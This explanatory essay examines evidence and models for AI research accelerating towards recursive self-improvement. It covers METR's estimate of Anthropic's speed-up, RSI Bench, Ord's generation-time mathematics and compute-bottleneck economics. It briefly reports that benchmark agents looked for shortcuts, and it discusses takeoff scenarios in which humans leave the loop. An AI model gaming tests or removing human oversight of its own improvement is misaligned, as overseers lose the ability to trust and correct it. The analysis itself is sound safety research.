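The public part of the case relies on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, and Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

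| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index like this also needs an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others. If a model moves from easy tasks to medium ones in one year and from medium to hard in the next, progress sped up only if the second gap is larger than the first, and nobody can measure those gaps directly. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally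 well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting change of pace more likely. Results from public models alone could also reflect a single jump, after which Anthropic carried on at the old pace.

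An explosion would require the pace of research to keep rising, not just to rise once and stay there. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make ten years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in five years. If the pace instead doubled every year, starting from twice the old one, it would make 62 years' worth in the same period. METR detected one change of pace, which is consistent with both scenarios.

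### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but other causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would still be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

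The interviews suggest that AI could have this effect by letting researchers run experiments they used to skip because an idea took a day or two to implement. One researcher said that people tried far more ideas with AI help. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast as normal. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff speed also differs from the pace of progress, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

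A doubling of progress and a twelvefold gain in personal speed are not necessarily in conflict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling would take. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth of the two adds up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better algorithms must contribute three. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before.
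2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Discovering things two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace grows. Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold.

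The answer depends heavily on the equal weights in step 2. With equal weights, it takes about 6 times the labour to make discoveries come 2.5 times as fast. It would take 4 times the labour if labour had two-thirds of the weight, and nearly 16 times if it had one-third.

Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But it might not compound, because by the same arithmetic, doubling the pace again, from four units a year to eight, would require algorithms to contribute seven. That takes 49 times the original labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Copies of Claude could supply the labour if Anthropic had enough chips to run them and their experiments.

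### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

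The bottleneck analysis matters most for takeoff because it bears on where the process would stop. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could help other AI developers go faster. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in a December 4 letter refusing to show the full report to a House of Commons committee. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard to check and says that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions. Hanson had expected useful innovations to spread from one AI project to others, and the redactions are an attempt to prevent that.

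According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a less cautious private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the July models may already have crossed it, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In an amended securities filing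 on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share had been under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers human oversight of AI agents and the company's use of computing power.

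Using models as raters makes it practical to assess a lot of work, but a rater from the same family as the worker may share its blind spots. A rise in Claude's share of the work also doesn't mean that people are doing less. If researchers kept doing 100 units of work and Claude added 35, Claude's share would be 26 percent. Nor does that share measure how much Claude contributes to progress. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

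The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures. In his projection, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, and automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. This is a long way to extend a trend that rose from almost nothing in six months. The trend would also slow if Claude took over the easily checked work first and left people with problems that have no clear test.

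### RSI Bench

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, has tried to measure what agents can do alone, whereas METR measured what people and AI achieve together. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 researchers. The tasks come from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data, designing a model's architecture and building better evaluators.

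An agent starts each task with code, data and a method that already works. It can run experiments and check them against a validation script without limit for up to 12 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Scale scores the result on a hidden test, where 0 is the starting method's performance and 100 is the best possible in theory. On one task the starting method solves 11 percent of the problems, so an agent that solves 74 percent has gained 63 of a possible 89 points and scores 71. Results worse than the starting method score below zero.

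Scale ran 13 models three times on every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 percent of the gap on average, while Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They found real progress in infrastructure and in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, but very little in pre-training. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

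But the scale makes some good results look poor, because the theoretical best may be out of reach. For some tasks it is zero loss, which for a language model would mean predicting every word of a text perfectly. Recursive's record-breaking NanoChat result, which cut the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109, closed only 2.8 percent of the gap to zero. If the pre-training tasks are scored similarly, 6.2 percent could be a substantial improvement. Comparing the agents with expert researchers on the same budget would show how weak the agents are.

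The benchmark also doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because an agent that often chooses the wrong experiment can still be very useful to a researcher who chooses the right one. Scale hypothesizes that agents must at least be good at these tasks before recursive self-improvement is possible. That is plausible for a loop that runs without people, but Anthropic's research appears to have sped up with agents that are not yet good at them.

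Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly five points higher. According to Scale, the two models were released about a month apart.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Before METR's measurements, the best evidence about such a loop was often the opinion of people who worked on it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a prepared set of topics. Field coded the transcripts by theme, and Claude helped sort the participants' positions into categories.

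The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Nearly all participants were willing to discuss this as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about its timing and speed. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

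Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected that at the final stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. By this account, Anthropic was somewhere in the middle of the path in late 2026. A participant from a leading company had described a tool that would make coding five times as fast, less than half the gain that Anthropic's staff reported a year later.

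The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. They found many participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, through related workshops or through contacts from an AI safety training programme, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously, whether as supporters or critics. The split between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers may both know more about unreleased systems and have more reason to believe in them.

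### Who supplies the open-ended part?

Critics of the claim that open-ended evolution is necessary can point to Anthropic as a counterexample. People and Claude choose changes they expect to help. They use benchmarks and human judgement to select among the results, which they preserve in code, data and trained models. Each model then helps to develop the next, so the improver gets better too. This process, as described, doesn't need blind variation or an archive of strange designs, and METR's best guess is that the rate of progress there has doubled. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and AIDE² produced a better research agent, but neither result shows that a company's overall progress sped up.

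Defenders can answer that people still do the open-ended part. Zitong Yang's two doubts about self-improving AI were that people decide what it should improve and that it cannot reliably check its own results. Both apply here. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already written down the goal and the test. RSI Bench agents also receive the problem and the scoring method in advance, and even then they often test the wrong ideas. On this view, the loop continues because people keep bringing it new problems.

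The state of Anthropic's benchmarks supports the defenders. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that these benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models are approaching the highest possible scores, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. The digital organisms in Avida stopped improving because the list of rewarded functions never grew, and Anthropic's models would face a similar limit if nobody extended their tests.

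This reply supports the claim that something in the loop must keep finding new problems, but not the claim that the loop must copy evolution's mechanism, since researchers at Anthropic choose problems with foresight.

A takeoff might be fast even if people still had to make its most open-ended decisions, as long as those decisions took little time. If choosing problems and judging results took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, and AI made everything else instant, they could work at most five times as fast. If Anthropic's staff really do work 12 times as fast, the parts of their work that AI doesn't speed up can have taken at most a twelfth of their time before AI. The polls are too imprecise to establish this, but that share of time is worth measuring.

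### An observation that would separate the two readings

The critics and the defenders disagree about what will happen when people leave more of the research to AI. A company could test this by running two research programmes with the same starting model and computing power. People would choose the problems and judge the results with AI's help in one programme, while AI would do both in the other. Outside evaluators would then test each programme's models on tasks written after the programmes began, and measure how well each model helped to build the next.

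The defenders would be wrong that people supply something essential if the AI-run programme kept pace with the other over several generations of models, and right if it started well and then stalled while the other continued. One generation would not be enough to tell, because the AI could work for a while on problems that people had already posed.

The AI's success would not show whether it needed open-ended search. To find out, the company would have to divide the AI-run programme as Zhang and colleagues divided the Darwin Gödel Machine. One half would keep a varied archive, including weak designs, and the other would always build on its best result. If the second half also kept improving, critics would have good evidence that open-ended search is at most helpful, not necessary.

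Companies may be unwilling or unable to take people out of the loop for that long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement so that people stay involved, according to White. A safer test would use records of ordinary work. For every improvement that goes into a new model, a company could note who posed the problem, who judged the result and how much the improvement contributed. Anthropic's 26 percent figure does not separate posing problems from judging results. If AI took over both for the most valuable improvements and the pace of progress held, that would strongly support the critics' reading. The defenders' reading would be much stronger if AI came to lead nearly all the well-specified work but progress still rose and fell with the supply of problems and judgements from people.

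## Toby Ord's model of how fast a self-improvement loop can run

Even if AI took over choosing the problems and judging the results, the pace of progress would depend on how much each new system improves on the last and how long each turn of the loop takes. In a paper from August 2026, Ord works out what kind of growth different combinations of the two produce. He gives no dates, but his model turns a dispute about whether the loop would stall into questions about quantities that researchers could measure.

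### Three kinds of growth

Let A be an AI system's capability and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. Economists often relate the two by the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The value of r determines the kind of growth:

- r below 1: growth is slower than exponential. With r at 0, A rises by a fixed amount each year.
- r equal to 1: growth is exponential, so A rises by the same percentage each year.
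- r above 1: the percentage itself keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a definite moment.

Ord calls growth that reaches infinity in finite time "singular". For example, suppose r is 2, A and k both start at 1, and time is in years. Then A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 after six months, 10 with about five weeks of the year left, and 1,000 with less than nine hours left.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation would stop applying before the critical moment, but it could still describe much of the rise, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic. Infinity can also be a sensible value on some scales. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making any.

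With this equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that other equations allow something in between. If dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that keeps A rising, the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

and growth is singular only if this time is finite. It is infinite when f(A) = A log A. That could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other. Starting from 10, A would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, without ever becoming infinite.

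### Why generation time matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous, so every gain speeds up research at once. A real loop moves in steps, because people or AI systems must design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next. Let Aₙ be capability after n generations and Tₙ the generation time of the nth. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

where tₙ is the moment when the nth generation is complete.

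If every generation takes equally long, growth cannot be singular, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The rule f(A) = A², which reached infinity in the continuous version, now takes A from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but still finite.

Ord proves that growth in this model is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

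- all the generation times together add up to a finite total;
- capability rises without limit over the generations.

To meet the first condition, generation time must fall towards zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so growth is not singular however large the gain per generation. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and growth is singular even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. But that total is about 100 years, so singular growth does not necessarily mean a fast takeoff.

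### A worked example

If capability doubles with each generation and every generation takes six months, capability grows exponentially, quadrupling each year.

If the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. They add up to 12 months, so infinitely many generations fit into a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar loop in 1985, in which AI researchers would keep making computers faster and each doubling of speed would halve the time they needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, all the rest would follow within another two.

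In the halving example, the tenth generation takes less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Nobody could train and test a new AI model that quickly. If every generation must take at least a month, the times are 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month for each later generation. Growth becomes exponential again, but capability now rises 4,096-fold a year instead of fourfold.

| Generation time | Capability after 12 months | Capability after 24 months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
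|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 4 | 16 | 60 months |
| Halves until it reaches three months | 8 | 128 | 33 months |
| Halves until it reaches one month | 16 | 65,536 | 17.5 months |
| Halves without limit | infinite | | just under 12 months |

The one-month floor rules out singular growth but delays the thousandfold rise by only five and a half months. Bostrom's model, in which growth is singular, takes almost exactly as long to produce a thousandfold rise as the version with this floor. The level of the floor therefore matters more to the speed of takeoff than whether growth is singular.

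Ord thinks a takeoff might go through similar phases. Progress would start out exponential, at human speed. AI would then shorten the generations, making growth faster than exponential until generation time reached its minimum. Growth would then be exponential again, but at a faster rate, until capability leveled off near some ceiling. Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast without any of this, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year.

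### What sets the floor

An organism's generation time usually changes little as it improves, as in dog breeding. Lenski's bacteria evolved to divide faster, but the daily transfers still limited how many generations they went through per day. Natural selection therefore cannot speed up the way a loop with shrinking generations can. AI differs because a better system can build its successor faster.

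How much faster the loop can run depends on the kind of improvement. Ord estimates that it takes decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the method of printing the finest details on chips), months for better pre-training, and seconds for changes to the code around a model. The loops that take seconds would probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself never changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, switching to a different language model once raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of rewriting the agent's code. Training runs and large experiments are therefore likely to limit how fast the loop can run. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

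Forethought, a research organisation, studied this limit in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a leading model took about three months at the time. Forethought roughly estimates that once AI does all AI research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would then take about 35 months.

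Retraining raises the number from five to six. Developers have to use one doubling to make training runs shorter, when they could otherwise have used it to make models better. This small effect assumes that runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden takeover, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and calculated how long efficiency would take to reach infinity:

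| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that if training runs still take 100 days, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless developers can improve models substantially without retraining them. The calculation sets no lower limit on how long a stage can take, so Ord's argument suggests that the last stages would take longer than the table shows.

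### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, and compares research to fishing in a pond where each later catch takes longer. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad calls this difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI faces it too, even though it may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge.

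This objection can be expressed as a change in generation time. Suppose that whenever an AI's capability doubles, so does the amount of research it can do in a month. If the next doubling requires h times as much research as the last, it takes h/2 times as long. With a first generation of six months and no floor, the results are:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Change in generation time | Time for ten doublings |
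|---|---|---|
| The same | halves | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | falls by a quarter | 23 months |
| Twice as much | stays the same | 60 months |
| Three times as much | rises by half | 57 years |

Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's main example, Moore's law, seems to meet this condition. Chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With one doubling every two years, each doubling required only about 14 percent more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply.

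That calculation leaves out the rising cost of chip factories and the physical limits that Thorstad also describes. The best transistors were already about ten times as wide as an atom. The calculation is also about chips, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI's ability to do research.

Thorstad also argues that capability grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Ord's discussion of scales weakens the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. There is no agreement about which scale is natural. It is less clear that this objection applies to weather forecasts.

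Thorstad and Ord agree that a short period of fast growth proves little. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the idea of an explosion by pointing to how much Alan Turing's ability achieved in early computing. Thorstad replies that this was one moment, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Ord shows that no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. If monthly growth were 10 percent, then 20, then 30 and so on, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace also covers only a limited period.

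### Can research effort replace computing power?

As AI systems improve, they can do more research on the same chips, but their experiments also need chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ percent.

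With σ at 0, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road. With σ above 1, labour can keep replacing computing power, and research can grow without limit even if the number of chips stays fixed. With σ below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually holds research back however many researchers there are. If the two inputs start out equally important, extra labour can never speed up research by more than a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

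| Elasticity, σ | Greatest possible speed-up with a fixed supply of chips |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing chips if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

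Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

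The data aren't good enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

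In a middle case, where σ equals 1, fixed computing power slows research without capping it. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving computing power about two-thirds of the weight cuts the estimated returns to research by a factor of three, which makes them too low for progress to keep accelerating.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to critics who took a σ of about 0.7 from studies of manufacturing. Those studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to equipment, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also count workers without accounting for workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In AI research, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

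A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought points out that the world's capacity to run such experiments fell over the previous decade, apparently without slowing the improvement of algorithms. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden the effect of this decline.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow a speed-up of at least 32-fold. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. These numbers are judgements based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

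A limit on the pace of research also sets a minimum generation time. If research can go at most six times as fast, a six-month generation can't get shorter than one month, as in the worked example. That minimum would then rise, because each new doubling would need more research while the pace stayed at its maximum.

A large workforce must also be able to work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Some steps in AI training likewise have to wait for earlier ones. If methods of dividing up research improve as fast as the workforce grows, an explosion goes ahead as usual. If they improve more slowly, the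 explosion comes later, or progress settles into faster exponential growth. Researchers have barely studied which of these applies.

More computing power may also become available during a takeoff. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes progress in other sectors and the extra output that pays for further research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The rest of the economy can therefore help overcome diminishing returns, but this takes longer than the months of a fast takeoff.

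### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = c × a / d

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, c is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and d is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 3 percent more productive, half of the benefit survives, and the next improvement becomes 1 percent harder. R is then 1.5, so gains grow from one cycle to the next, whereas they would fade if R were below 1.

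Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be fast with R below 1, and R can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. If a gain takes time τ to lead to better research, its effect can grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ. With R at 2 and a delay of six months, the effect can at most double every six months, as in the example with fixed generations.

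Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay. The baseline without feedback reaches AGI in 24 years, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, and the other values are illustrative:

| Strength of feedback, a | Highest R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
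| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than the six-month delay. Improvements made after AGI had no time to feed back into research, so earlier improvements must have driven the whole step. Capability can therefore rise very far within one turn of the loop, even though a fixed delay rules out singular growth.

R falls below 1 in every scenario as capability approaches the limit of the current research paradigm. A new kind of model or a new theory can move that limit and start another period of growth. Sharing research between laboratories can also raise R. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 and each also gives the other gains worth 0.5, their combined R is 1.2, so progress can amplify itself across an industry even when it could not within any single company. Anthropic's decision to withhold its research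 methods would weaken this effect.

### How each view of evolution changes the result

The dispute about evolution mainly concerns whether improvements keep coming. The speed of takeoff also depends on generation time, research effort and computing power, so none of the three possible positions is enough to determine it.

If self-improvement needs open-endedness and AI lacks it, the limit of the paradigm stays fixed and the loop eventually stalls. Shorter generations cannot prevent this. Gains of 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on compound to only about 21 percent, even if infinitely many generations fit into a year. But the loop may speed up for a while before it stalls. If existing ideas and goals leave room for ten doublings, the version with a one-month floor completes them in 17.5 months. If they leave room for only two, it stalls after nine months at four times its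 starting capability.

If open-endedness is necessary but language models supply it by finding new problems and concepts, the limit keeps moving. The loop can then take off if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. It would accelerate until it reached the minimum generation time, then keep growing exponentially at a fast rate. But if each doubling needed three times as much research as the last, the loop would take 57 years to complete ten doublings, even though it kept producing new things.

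Solutions to new problems may also take longer to check. If a new concept needed two years of use before anyone could judge it, each generation that relied on such a concept would take at least two years. AI could also be slow to learn new kinds of work if it needed millions of recorded examples of every job. Forethought examined that objection and doubted that a data shortage would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

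The remaining position is that ordinary engineering towards fixed goals can take AI far beyond human level. If so, a lack of open-endedness would not stall progress, but the other limits would still apply. With a fixed supply of chips and an elasticity of 0.71, research could never go more than six times as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. If the elasticity were above 1, training runs were short and ideas became harder to find only slowly, the same engineering could produce a fast takeoff. So someone who thinks open-endedness is unnecessary can expect slower progress than someone who thinks it is essential and that language models already have it.
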